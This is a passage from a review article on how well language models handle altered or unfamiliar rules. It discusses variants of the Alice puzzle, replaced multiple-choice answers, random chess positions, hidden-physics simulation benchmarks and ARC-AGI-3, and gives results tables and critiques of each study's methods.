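Because the original question had been public since May 2024, the researchers tested reasoning models on newer ones. In one, Alice has 3 male and 6 female friends, and all of these people are friends with each other and nobody else. The question is how many female friends one of the men has, and the answer is again 7. The table compares average accuracy on six versions of this problem with scores on MATH-500, the set of competition problems.

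| Model | MATH-500 | Alice's friends |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| Llama 70B trained on R1's output | 94.5% | 53.7% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| Llama 8B trained on R1's output | 89.1% | 15.0% |
| Qwen 7B trained on R1's output | 92.8% | 10.7% |
| Qwen 32B trained on R1's output | 94.3% | 0.3% |

Reasoning models generally did much better than ordinary ones, but most still varied a lot between versions. Their MATH-500 scores, all between 89% and 97%, would not have predicted such large differences on an easier problem. The 0.3% score is suspiciously low, because a model that guessed a small number at random would be right about 10% of the time. This model must have made the same mistake nearly every time, either in its reasoning or in the form of its answer.

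Two stronger reasoning models, o3-mini and o1-preview, averaged above 70% on this problem and two harder ones, and their accuracy varied much less. But on a harder problem about groups of colleagues, o1-preview's accuracy still ranged from below 60% to above 80% when only one number changed.

Nezhurina and colleagues also looked for signs of contamination. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the original question, answered it almost perfectly but did much worse on a variant in which Alice has 3 sisters, her brother Bob has 6 brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has. They suspect that the original question was in the model's training data. To show that such training could produce this pattern, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original question. Its accuracy rose from near zero to nearly 100% on most versions of that question, but stayed low on the variant.

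This experiment shows what contamination can do, but not that it affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nezhurina and colleagues found in 2024 that Claude 3 Opus, which came out before the question was public, also did far worse on the variant than on the original. The variant may simply be harder for some models.

GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues released in October 2024, also takes the template approach. It turns problems from GSM8K, the school word problems that MatheMagic uses, into templates and fills in new values. New numbers alone don't always reveal an overstated score. Adding irrelevant details lowered accuracy more than changing the numbers did, according to *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025). Nezhurina and colleagues argue that GSM-Symbolic gives no conclusive evidence of failure in strong models, because models such as GPT-4o handled its simple variations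 well.

### Removing the right option

Another test keeps a multiple-choice question the same but removes the expected answer. *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2026) replaces the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes correct. For example, a question might ask for the capital of Australia and offer Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and Canberra. With Canberra replaced, the model has to reject the other three cities.

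The study covered 16 models and two sets of questions. MMLU is a public benchmark with 57 subjects, and 13,346 of its questions suited the change. UNED-Access 2024 has 950 suitable questions from Spanish university entrance exams and has never been public. Accuracy fell by 10% to 93% of its original value, depending on the model and the questions. A drop from 80% to 40%, for example, counts as a 50% fall. The table gives some of the 2025 paper's scores on the English versions.

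| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, replaced | UNED, original | UNED, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 60% | 54% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 92% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 85% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 87% | 53% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 30% | 75% | 41% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66% | 9% | 72% | 14% |

Sánchez Salido and colleagues conclude that the models with the largest falls mostly answer from memory. Accuracy on the private questions, which no model should have seen in training, still fell by 50% on average, compared with 57% on MMLU, so memorised test items are unlikely to be the main reason for the falls. The 7-point difference may reflect contamination of MMLU, but the two sets also differ in subject matter and difficulty. The 2025 paper also interprets small differences between English and Spanish as signs of contamination, but the 2026 summary describes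 them as minimal.

A model could be recalling facts rather than test items. A model that links Australia with Canberra has learned a true and useful fact, and it should be able to detect that Canberra isn't among the answer options. If it picks Sydney instead, it has learned the right fact but hasn't used it to check the options.

Some of the fall probably comes from models avoiding the new option. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so GPT-3.5's 9% means it avoided "None of the other answers". Sánchez Salido and colleagues point out that options like this are common in exams but seldom correct. They could have measured the effect by replacing a wrong option, rather than the right one, with the phrase, because a model that merely avoids the phrase would then lose no accuracy.

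Questions that ask for the best option are also a problem, because the second best may be a defensible answer once the best is removed. The prompts also didn't ask for a chain of thought, which would have helped most with checking each option in turn. The two reasoning models in the study, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1-70B, had some of the smallest falls. Other superficial features matter besides the option's wording. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Badly Generalize*, report poor generalisation when the length of the options or irrelevant nouns in the question changed.

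### Familiar and unfamiliar chess positions

Public databases record which chess positions have occurred in real games, so researchers can estimate how familiar a position is to a model without access to its training data. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) keeps the ordinary rules throughout its tests, unlike the 2023 task with swapped knights and bishops. The researchers prepared 500 positions in each of three classes.

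Each familiar position had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games by strong players. The researchers made the intermediate positions by playing ten random legal moves for each side from the usual starting position and discarding any resulting position found in the database. They made the unfamiliar ones by placing both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

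Each model received a position as a line of text and had to name the best move. Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, then rated the move by its centipawn loss. A centipawn is a hundredth of a pawn's value.

```
centipawn loss = min( max(0, value before the move − value after it), 1,000 )

generalisation ratio = average loss on unfamiliar positions
                       ÷ average loss on familiar positions
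```

The best move has a loss of 0 centipawns, and a loss above 100 is a serious mistake. An illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000, the same as allowing checkmate. In one unfamiliar position, White was more than three pawns ahead, but GPT-5 chose a legal move with a loss of 992, which turned a winning position into a losing one.

The researchers tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort in autumn 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash at their lowest settings in March 2026. The table shows the percentage of illegal moves, the average loss and the ratio between the losses. Models gave each move in two notations. The GPT rows use one notation and the remaining rows use the other. This difference can change the figures by a few points but doesn't affect the pattern.

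| Model | Illegal, familiar | Illegal, intermediate | Illegal, unfamiliar | Loss, familiar | Loss, unfamiliar | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% | 648 | 989 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% | 175 | 849 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% | 56 | 838 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% | 35 | 830 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% | 14 | 729 | 52 |
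| GPT-5, moderate effort | 0% | 0% | 12.4% | 9 | 287 | 31 |

Every model did worst on the unfamiliar positions. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 gave no legal move in more than half of the random positions, yet they would have appeared to follow the rules of chess almost always if the test had used only well-known openings.

### What the generalisation ratio hides

A ratio of 1 would mean that a model plays unfamiliar positions as well as familiar ones. GPT-3.5 scores best on this measure only because it played familiar positions almost as badly as unfamiliar ones. Pleiss and colleagues note that the ratio is meaningful only if a model beats random play on familiar positions, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did not.

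The ratio can mislead for better models too. More reasoning cut GPT-5's loss on unfamiliar positions by about two thirds, yet its ratio rose from 15 to 31 (16 to 25 in the other notation) because its loss on familiar positions fell by an even larger share. Gemini 3 Flash has the worst ratio in the table, although it had the lowest loss on unfamiliar positions among models with little reasoning. Losses are capped at 1,000 but can get very close to zero, so a high ratio often means that the model plays familiar positions well.

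Reasoning removed most of GPT-5's loss on both familiar (77%) and unfamiliar (65%) positions. At moderate effort, the model used about 3,400 tokens on a familiar position and 17,000 on an unfamiliar one, so its loss fell by 22.5% per 1,000 tokens on familiar positions but by only 3.8% on unfamiliar ones. Pleiss and colleagues infer from this difference that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. That inference also calls for caution, because the total reductions were not very different, and a person would also need more steps without a known opening to rely on.

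Bad moves can also do more damage in random positions, where pieces are often unprotected and one careless move can lose the game. To allow for this, the researchers left out illegal moves and compared each model with a program that picks legal moves at random. In familiar positions, GPT-5 at minimal effort had about a quarter of the random program's loss. In unfamiliar ones, none of the GPT models without extra reasoning did better than the random program. Good moves were available, since Leela Chess Zero, a neural network built for chess, had an average loss of no more than 54 in any of the three classes with two seconds per move.

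### Kings in check

Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their strongest evidence, because the rules that decide whether a move is legal are the same in every position. But the player to move is in check more often in the unfamiliar positions, which makes illegal moves much more likely. A player in check must end the attack on the king at once by moving the king, capturing the attacker or blocking its path. Any other move is illegal, even if the piece moves in its normal way.

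The side to move was in check in 54.0% of the unfamiliar positions, 3.4% of the intermediate ones and 0.4% of the familiar ones. This is a side effect of placing pieces at random. The generator ensured that the side that had just moved was not in check, as the rules require, but did not limit checks against the side to move.

Positions with a check account for between 57% and 97% of each model's illegal moves in the unfamiliar class. GPT-3.5 made an illegal move in 99.3% of the unfamiliar positions with a check and 87.8% of those without. For GPT-5 at moderate effort, the figures were 21.9% and 0.9%, the latter being about two illegal moves in 230 positions.

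Even when positions in check are excluded, every model made more illegal moves in unfamiliar positions than in intermediate ones. GPT-4o's rate, for example, rose from 32.7% to 51.7%. Some of the effect therefore remains for models with little reasoning, but GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made almost no illegal moves on random boards unless it was in check.

Responding to check is part of the rules, so failing to do so is a real error. But the comparison can't show whether unfamiliarity caused it, because the familiar class contained only two checks and a model might also overlook checks in positions from ordinary games. Testing the models on well-known positions with the king in check would distinguish between these explanations.

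Claude's illegal-move rate is also unreliable because the researchers limited its replies to 1,024 tokens, and 200 of its 500 replies on unfamiliar positions reached the limit. These replies began with written reasoning, although the prompt allowed only a short structured answer. The researchers counted a reply as an illegal move if it was cut off before giving a legal one. Without the cut-off replies, the rate falls from 72.0% to 54.3%, so more than half of the recorded illegal moves in this class were unfinished or badly formatted answers. The remaining 300 positions may be easier than average, so 54.3% isn't a reliable estimate either.

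Claude may have been working out the position and needed more room to reason. The models also had to reconstruct the board from a line of text. Random positions produce unusual text, so some illegal moves may come from misreading the board rather than misapplying the rules.

No people played these positions, but Pleiss and colleagues expect that people would slow down on a random board and still follow the rules. They cite a 2023 experiment in which novices and experts made errors less than 1% of the time when detecting checks, even when letters replaced the usual piece symbols. Detecting checks is much simpler than choosing a legal move among twenty scattered pieces, so the experiment gives their expectation only limited support.

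### A transformer trained only on chess

A much smaller model followed the rules far better. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on about 525 million chess positions, each labelled with Stockfish's choice of move. The model has 270 million weights, and nothing in the program forced it to make legal moves.

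Before training, the researchers removed every position in which a side had more pieces of one kind than it starts with, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. They were therefore certain that the model had never seen such positions, which nobody can establish for GPT-5. The table shows how often the model made a legal move in these positions and how often it chose the same move as Stockfish.

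| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with the removed features | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Too many pieces of one kind | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 15 knights and 4 rooks against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

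The model had learned rules for how the pieces move that didn't depend on where they usually stand. Its low agreement with Stockfish on the Chess960 starting positions doesn't necessarily mean it played poorly, since several first moves are usually good. With the 15 knights, though, its move was among Stockfish's top ten only 13.8% of the time, so it was following the rules without any useful plan.

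These results show that a transformer can apply the rules of chess in positions unlike its training data. They may not extend to GPT-5 or Claude, because general language models are trained on far less chess and learn it as one subject among many. The unusual positions also differ between the studies. Against a lone king, White can't be in check, so a move is legal as long as the piece moves in its normal way and White's king doesn't move next to Black's. On the puzzles, all four of the small model's illegal moves involved a pinned piece, one that can't move because it shields its own king. Like the larger models, it had the most trouble when legality depended on the king's safety.

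The model's strategy transferred less well to Chess960 than its ability to make legal moves. In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, but the goal and the way the pieces move are unchanged. Mészáros and colleagues entered the model in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It scored 61% of the possible points and finished third of six in standard chess, but scored 36% and finished fifth in Chess960. About 99% of its Chess960 moves were still legal.

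On the website Lichess, by contrast, the model's rating was about the same in Chess960 (1571) as in standard chess (1550). The researchers suggest that people also rely on memorised openings, so a shuffled start hurts them too, whereas Stockfish searches for good moves in the same way from any position. That is plausible, but the model's opponents also differed between the two games. It played people in 57% of its Chess960 games but only 14% of its fast standard games, and other programs in the rest.

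In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. This changes the goal as well as the position, so it is closer to an altered-rule task. The model came last in the Horde tournament with 15% of the points, although 96% of its moves were legal. Its only input was the current position, which did not include the new goal. It still won 76 of its 250 games as Black, perhaps because capturing pieces is usually good in standard chess too.

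## When the new rules must be discovered: altered physics and unknown games

The chess transformer had no way to find out that Horde has a different goal. Other tests also hide the new rule but give the model a chance to work it out by experimenting. When researchers altered arithmetic without stating the rule, they supplied solved examples, but in most of the tests below, the model has to collect its own evidence.

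Having to discover the rules adds new ways to fail. Suppose that heavier objects fall more slowly in a simulated room, with an acceleration proportional to 1/√mass. The model has to detect that a heavy ball lands later than expected, then choose an experiment that isolates the cause, such as dropping two balls from the same height that are identical except for mass. It then has to infer the rule from the results and apply it, for example by predicting that a ball four times as heavy will have half the acceleration and take 41% longer to land. A model that never varies the mass has a different weakness from one that finds the rule and then miscalculates, but both may get the same score.

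### Twenty-two worlds with hidden forces

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) presents 22 simulated worlds in which particles move under a hidden law. In one world, the force between particles weakens unusually fast with distance. In another, invisible particles pull on the visible ones. The prompt includes a warning that the laws may differ from those of our universe, so the model doesn't have to infer this itself.

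The model has up to 16 rounds of experiments. In most worlds, it places test particles, sets their speeds and sometimes their masses or charges, and chooses the measurement times. A simulator returns the particles' positions and velocities, with a little random noise. The model can also propose a law and have a program fit the law's constants to the data. When it finishes, it submits an explanation in words and a Python program that predicts how particles will move.

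A run passes if the program's mean squared error on new particles is less than a tenth of the variance in their paths and the explanation scores at least 9 out of 10. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, grades the explanation against a rubric written by people. The explanation must also score well because a flexible formula can fit the data without describing what causes the motion.

In the oscillator world, one particle stays at the centre and another moves around it. The moving particle's acceleration towards the centre is

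```
0.8 × (p1 / p2) × cos(πt / 2) / r
```

where p1 is the strength of the central particle, p2 is the moving particle's inertia, r is the distance between them and t is the time. The cosine changes sign, so the centre attracts the particle until t = 1, repels it until t = 3, and then attracts it again. The cycle repeats every four units of time.

Wiemann and colleagues describe two runs of Claude Opus 4.7 in this world. In the successful run, the model noticed after the first round that the velocities were oscillating, so it requested measurements over a much longer period. It concluded that the force depended on time, had the program fit the constants, and submitted the correct law in round four.

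In the failed run, the model guessed from the earliest measurements that the force was a steady attraction proportional to 1/r. It then chose shorter and shorter experiments. At t = 0.2 the cosine is still 0.95, so the force seems almost constant and noise can easily hide the difference, which meant these experiments could only confirm the guess. The model submitted it in round five, with eleven rounds unused. Since the same model found the right law in the other run, its choice of experiments better explains this failure than an inability to form the rule.

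### Which step failed?

Each of the 11 models tried every world five times. The table shows the expected share of worlds passed in a single attempt, the share passed at least once in five attempts, and the average explanation score.

| Model | One attempt | Five attempts | Explanation (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% | 0.59 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 4.5% | 9.1% | 0.33 |
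| Kimi K2.5 | 2.6% | 9.1% | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 9.1% | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.9% | 4.5% | 0.29 |

Four of the other five models never passed a world. Only Opus 4.7 passes about half of the worlds, and only with five attempts, although Wiemann and colleagues say that the strongest models do.

These scores don't give a default-altered gap because there is no matching set of worlds with ordinary physics. The closest is a world with an inverse-square attraction, the form that gravity takes in our universe. In four of its five runs there, GPT-5.5 found the right force but failed because its program broke down when a test particle passed straight through the centre, where the formula gives an infinite force. Those failures came from numerical programming, not unfamiliar physics.

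Wiemann and colleagues looked for the main cause of each failure by the two best models in the 11 worlds they have published, covering only runs whose predictions were too inaccurate. They sorted the causes into seven categories, which the table groups under the four steps.

| Step that failed | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing: dismissed a real effect as noise, or ignored a poor fit | 6 | 2 |
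| Choosing experiments: didn't separate rival laws, or stopped too early | 11 | 1 |
| Forming the rule: never considered the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Applying it: wrote a faulty program | 7 | 8 |
| All failed runs | 30 | 20 |

Fifteen of the 50 failures were therefore mainly problems with the program. The exact counts are uncertain because Opus 4.7 classified the failures, including those from its own runs, and had to pick a single cause for each.

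Experiments that varied the number of rounds support the contrast between the two models. Opus 4.7 kept improving as the limit rose from two rounds to 16, while GPT-5.5's pass rate and explanations hardly improved beyond four. GPT-5.5 seems to settle on a type of law early and then adjust its constants. Both models did worse when a program placed the particles at random, so choosing their own experiments helped somewhat.

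The worlds with hidden objects were among the hardest. In one, 10 invisible and 20 visible particles pull on the test particles. Neither model proposed invisible sources in any run, even though the training data of both must have included a great deal about dark matter. In one run, Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration near the particles that was 6.7 times as large as the visible ones could explain, and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion. Evidently, a model can know an idea from text and still not think of it when it would explain the data.

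### Published formulas with new terms

Many of these worlds are unlike anything in a textbook, so remembering a formula is of limited use. Other tests change part of a known law. In NewtonBench, for example, gravity might weaken with distance to the power of 1.5 instead of 2. A model can get part of the answer by recalling the usual formula, so it is important to distinguish recall from discovery.

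*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with 118 problems from current research, each in two versions. In the real version, the model receives existing data and tries to find a formula that fits new observations better than the published ones do. In the parallel version, it starts with no data and queries a simulator. The simulator follows a published formula with a structural change, such as an extra term that makes earthquake shaking weaken further with distance. The simulator's constants and random noise are based on the real data.

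The researchers first checked which published formulas the models knew. They described only the input and output variables and asked each model for the formula five times. If at least three of the five answers matched the published formula, they counted it as recalled. All 14 models recalled the formula for 11 of the problems, and none recalled it for 46.

In the parallel version, an answer scores 0.5 if it has the structure of the published formula and 1 if it also includes every change. For formulas that all the models had recalled, 92% of answers recovered at least the published structure, compared with 61% for formulas that none had recalled. But in both groups, 12% to 13% of answers recovered the full hidden law. For the Beer–Lambert law, which relates the light a solution absorbs to its concentration, all 14 models recovered the published form and none found the change.

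Recall therefore helped models find the old part of the law but not noticeably the new part. Among answers that had at least the published structure, about 14% were complete when every model knew the formula and about 20% when none did. Models may stop looking once a familiar formula fits reasonably well. But there were only 11 problems where every model knew the formula, so the difference could easily be due to chance or to which terms were added.

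Results also varied widely between models. GPT-6 recovered 42% of the full laws, including 39% of those based on formulas that no model had recalled, while GPT-4o-mini recovered none. So a recent model can find new structure, but still unreliably. Some added terms may have effects too small to detect through the noise, and giving scientists the same task and number of queries would show how much this matters.

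In the real version, models beat the published formula on 36% of the problems where none had recalled it, compared with 12% where all had. Well-known formulas may be harder to improve on, so this gap doesn't establish that recall hinders discovery. A formula that fits the data better can also get the physics wrong. On a nuclear physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

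### No hint that anything has changed

In all these tests, the model is told that there is a law to find. *LongChang*, which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, omits that hint and uses the prompt "Explore freely and report what you learn." The model has up to 100 turns in a simulated room, where it can push, throw, hold and drop balls and boxes, and build simple equipment such as a pendulum.

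Fourteen of the 15 scenes have one altered law each, and the other has ordinary physics as a control. In one altered scene, heavier objects fall more slowly, as in the example at the start of this section. In another, balls swap colours when they touch.

A report counts as a discovery only if it identifies the whole law, including the objects and conditions it applies to, and if recorded experiments support all of its claims. The percentages are consistent with three runs per scene, which would be 42 runs with altered physics for each of the 12 models. The table shows four of these models.

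| Model | Right law | Claims supported | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.0% | 97.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 7.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 38.1% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra made seven discoveries and the other 11 models made none. But Claude Opus 5 identified the right law almost as often, seven times to GPT-6 Astra's eight. Their discovery counts differ because a report must also support its claims with evidence, and one unsupported claim is enough to fail it. Opus 5 explored for more than twice as many turns on average, so it may have had more to report and more chances to make an unsupported claim.

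The judge may also have influenced this result. GPT-6.1 Sol, which marked all the reports, comes from the same company as GPT-6 Astra. Yang and colleagues used no human marking, so it is unclear whether experts would also have rejected every report by Opus 5. In the study of published formulas, by contrast, five experts checked a sample of 135 structural judgements, and the model judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

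In some runs, models do fail to follow up on something odd. In scene 15, a constant force pushes the red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object switches the force off for ten units of time. In one run, GPT-6 Astra was planning a collision test when the red ball began to move without being touched. The model postponed the test, measured the delay, tried pushing the blue ball, and found the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but carried on with its original plan.

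GPT-6 Astra also chose an experiment that distinguished two explanations. After red and blue balls changed colour in a collision, it considered whether they had exchanged colours or each had flipped between red and blue. It then made two red balls collide. Both would stay red if they exchanged colours and turn blue if they flipped. They stayed red, which supported the exchange explanation.

But failing to notice the altered physics can't be the only obstacle. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that the room might have unusual laws and gave it a clue about the scene, it still made discoveries in only 28.6% of runs, compared with 16.7% without the hints. With 42 runs in each condition, the 95% interval for the difference is about −6 to 30 points, so it's uncertain whether the hints helped. GPT-6 Astra often stopped with a true but incomplete finding, for example that certain red balls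 attract each other, without working out how the attraction changes with distance. Raising the limit to 500 turns didn't help, because the model still stopped after about 40.

The model may have failed partly because it didn't know what counted as a complete answer. Someone told to explore a room and report what they learn could reasonably say that the red balls attract each other and stop there. The low discovery rate is good evidence that models don't look for a complete law unprompted, but weaker evidence that they can't find one.

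The control scene tests for the opposite mistake, reporting an anomaly where the physics is ordinary. Without it, a model that reported an anomaly in every scene would appear to detect anomalies well. The judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports on the control scene (36.1%), either for claiming a false anomaly or for explaining ordinary physics without enough evidence. For example, a DeepSeek model concluded that a grey tile had less friction because a ball travelled further on it after equal pushes. The ball was already moving before each push, so its starting speed could have caused the difference.

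### Real laws in imaginary worlds

A model that infers the wrong rule may have misread the evidence or fallen back on a real-world law. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, looked for signs that models were falling back on real-world laws. The model receives ten or twelve observations in everyday language and runs no experiments. It has to infer rules from the observations, restate them precisely, predict what happens in new situations and review its own work. Each stage starts a new session that contains only the model's earlier answers, and the instructions ban words such as "acceleration" and "energy".

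In the first world, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration, so a pushed block moves at full speed immediately and stops when the push ends. The second follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavier things fall faster. In the third, Decay World, every directly measurable quantity loses 1% of its value each second. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had five trials per world. Together they passed 6 of 15 trials in the first world, 6 in the second and none in the third.

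Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the clearest example of applying a real-world law to an altered world. In four of its five trials in the first world, it inferred the ordinary relation between force and acceleration, although the observations plainly contradicted it. GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five of its trials there but failed three because its list of rules was repetitive or badly organised. Judged on physics alone, the models would have passed nine trials in that world instead of six.

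In Decay World, the models never predicted a change in the wrong direction, but 23 of their 60 numerical predictions were wrong. Zhang traces most of these errors to energy. For instance, a model might assume that a spring's energy, rather than the width of its swing, loses 1% a second. Energy is proportional to the square of the width, so the width would lose only about 0.5% a second. After 100 seconds, a 10 cm swing would measure about 6 cm instead of the correct 3.7 cm.

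This is fairly good evidence that familiar physics can interfere with the calculation even when a model has described the new rule correctly. But the figure of 23 probably overstates the effect. Zhang sorted predictions into three groups: right, right direction but wrong size, and wrong direction. An arithmetic mistake would therefore be grouped with an error caused by using the familiar law.

The rule of Decay World is also inconsistent. The width of a pendulum's swing and the height its weight reaches are both easy to measure, but for small swings the height is proportional to the square of the width. If the width shrinks by 1%, the height must shrink by about 2%, so they can't both shrink by 1%. A model that works out one quantity from another may reason correctly and still be marked wrong.

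The pass rate of zero also makes the models look worse than they were, because a trial passes only if every prediction is right. A model that gets each of four numerical predictions right 62% of the time, which was the average, will get all four right only about 15% of the time, even before the other stages are counted. The models were also poor at finding their own mistakes. Across all three worlds, 30 trials contained an error in the physics, and in 22 of them the models reported none when they reviewed their work.

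### Judges that are unreliable in different ways

Deciding whether a paragraph of rules amounts to Aristotle's physics takes judgement, so Zhang used two models as judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If they disagreed on more than a quarter of the answers in a world, a person settled the disagreements, which happened in all three worlds. The table shows how often each judge was right in the first round that a person checked.

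| World | Disagreements | Anthropic's model right | OpenAI's model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle's physics | 17 | 3 | 14 |
| Force = mass × velocity | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Decay World | 18 | 12 | 6 |

Someone who had tested the judges only on Aristotle's physics would have chosen OpenAI's model, which was the worse judge in the other two worlds. In Decay World, it sometimes reported a banned word that didn't appear in the answer. At other times it flagged a word in the answer that wasn't on the list of banned words.

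The human check catches mistakes only when the judges disagree. If both wrongly detect Newton's physics, or both miss it, the error stays in the results. Gemini was also the only tested model without a judge from its own company, and it did worst in the first two worlds. Zhang acknowledges that judges may favour related models but didn't measure this.

Strict rules about wording also complicate scoring. In one answer about Aristotle's world, Claude wrote that it would not use the standard result that a feather falls the same way as an iron ball. Zhang counted this as a leak of real physics because mentioning a banned idea, even to reject it, counts as using it. But a model that knows the default answer and deliberately sets it aside is doing what an altered-rule test asks for.

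Checking a submitted program against a simulator avoids most of these problems, though it introduces the programming errors seen in DiscoverPhysics. Testing whether a model understood a law, rather than merely fitted it, is hard to do without a judge.

### Changing the evidence during a game

Forming a rule by experiment also means being ready to revise a conclusion when earlier evidence turns out to be wrong. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 474 games. In a simple example, the model finds a hidden number from 1 to 4 by asking whether it is odd and whether it is greater than 2. Other games hide a sequence, a tree or a network, and some hide a rule that the model has to infer. The prompt explains how to play, and each game has five levels of difficulty.

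The researchers then changed the games in four ways. They gave the same puzzle a new story, for example by turning the points of a network into patients who might infect each other. In other versions, they added irrelevant text or left the record of a previous game in the conversation. In the fourth, which they call "counterfactual revision", the game answers the model's second question wrongly and corrects the answer on the next turn. Despite the name, this changes only the evidence, not the rules.

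| Model | Original | New story | Irrelevant text | Previous game | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2% | 69.1% | 70.3% | 77.5% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 47.0% | 42.8% | 49.7% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 45.5% | 44.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.7% | 43.3% | 40.3% | 44.4% | 36.0% |

The corrected answer lowered success by 10.5 points on average, compared with 2.3 points for a new story and 3.7 for irrelevant text. A previous game did not lower success. Fan and colleagues conclude that models are much worse at revising their beliefs than at ignoring surface changes.

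That may be right, but the test could also penalise fast players. In the number game, two questions are enough to identify the number, so a good player would submit an answer before seeing the correction and lose. Most of the games take longer, but the results in the table are consistent with this. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 needed the fewest turns in the games they won, about seven and eight, and the false answer hurt their results the most. DeepSeek-3.2 needed nearly 14 turns and was hurt the least. Counting only games in which the model saw the correction would show whether speed explains the difference.

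### ARC-AGI-3

The best-known test of unfamiliar rules is ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games launched in March 2026 that come with no stated rules or goal. Scores rose quickly and depend heavily on how much of its earlier work a model can keep. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). It scored 99.9% with a setup adapted to its provider (EconoTimes, 2026). By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with such a setup, and the winner of a separate competition for open-source systems had scored 72.56% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*,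 2026). The best models can therefore discover the rules of an unfamiliar game, and some earlier low scores came from the test setup rather than the models. But these games have no familiar version with different rules, so success at them doesn't show that a model can set aside a rule it already knows.

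## Why models fall back on the usual rule, and what training changes

A model may get a base-9 sum wrong for at least three reasons. It may have stored answers for the common case and have no method that works without them. It may be able to use the new rule, but stronger associations from training interfere. Or it may apply the new rule but make a mistake in one of the extra steps.

### What each explanation predicts

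In base 9, 27 + 62 is 100, and the default answer is 89. The table shows what each explanation predicts for this sum.

| Explanation | Likely wrong answer | What should lower accuracy | What should raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | 89, or a guess | A rarer rule | More training text that uses the rule |
| Competition | 89, or 90 if only the last column is in base 9 | A more familiar default rule | A reminder, an example or time to reason |
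| Slips | 80, from a lost carry | More steps | Checking each step |

Counting default answers can't distinguish stored answers from competition, because both explanations predict 89. Researchers have to change something else and see whether the model recovers. Thimmaiah and colleagues did this in their programming test. Most models did much worse when familiar symbols swapped meanings than when the symbols were new, which points to competition.

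Other results are better explained by stored answers. For example, GPT-4 scored higher in bases 8 and 16, which are more common, than in base 9. Its wrong single-digit sums in base 16 suggest that a model may store the small facts used in a calculation rather than whole answers. The cause of errors can also change as a model gets more help. In MatheMagic, solved examples turned some default answers into new mistakes.

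*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) uses a task on which similar explanations make different predictions. In a shift cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so with a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW. The model has to recover the original word. The procedure is the same for every shift, but shifts differ in difficulty and in how common they are.

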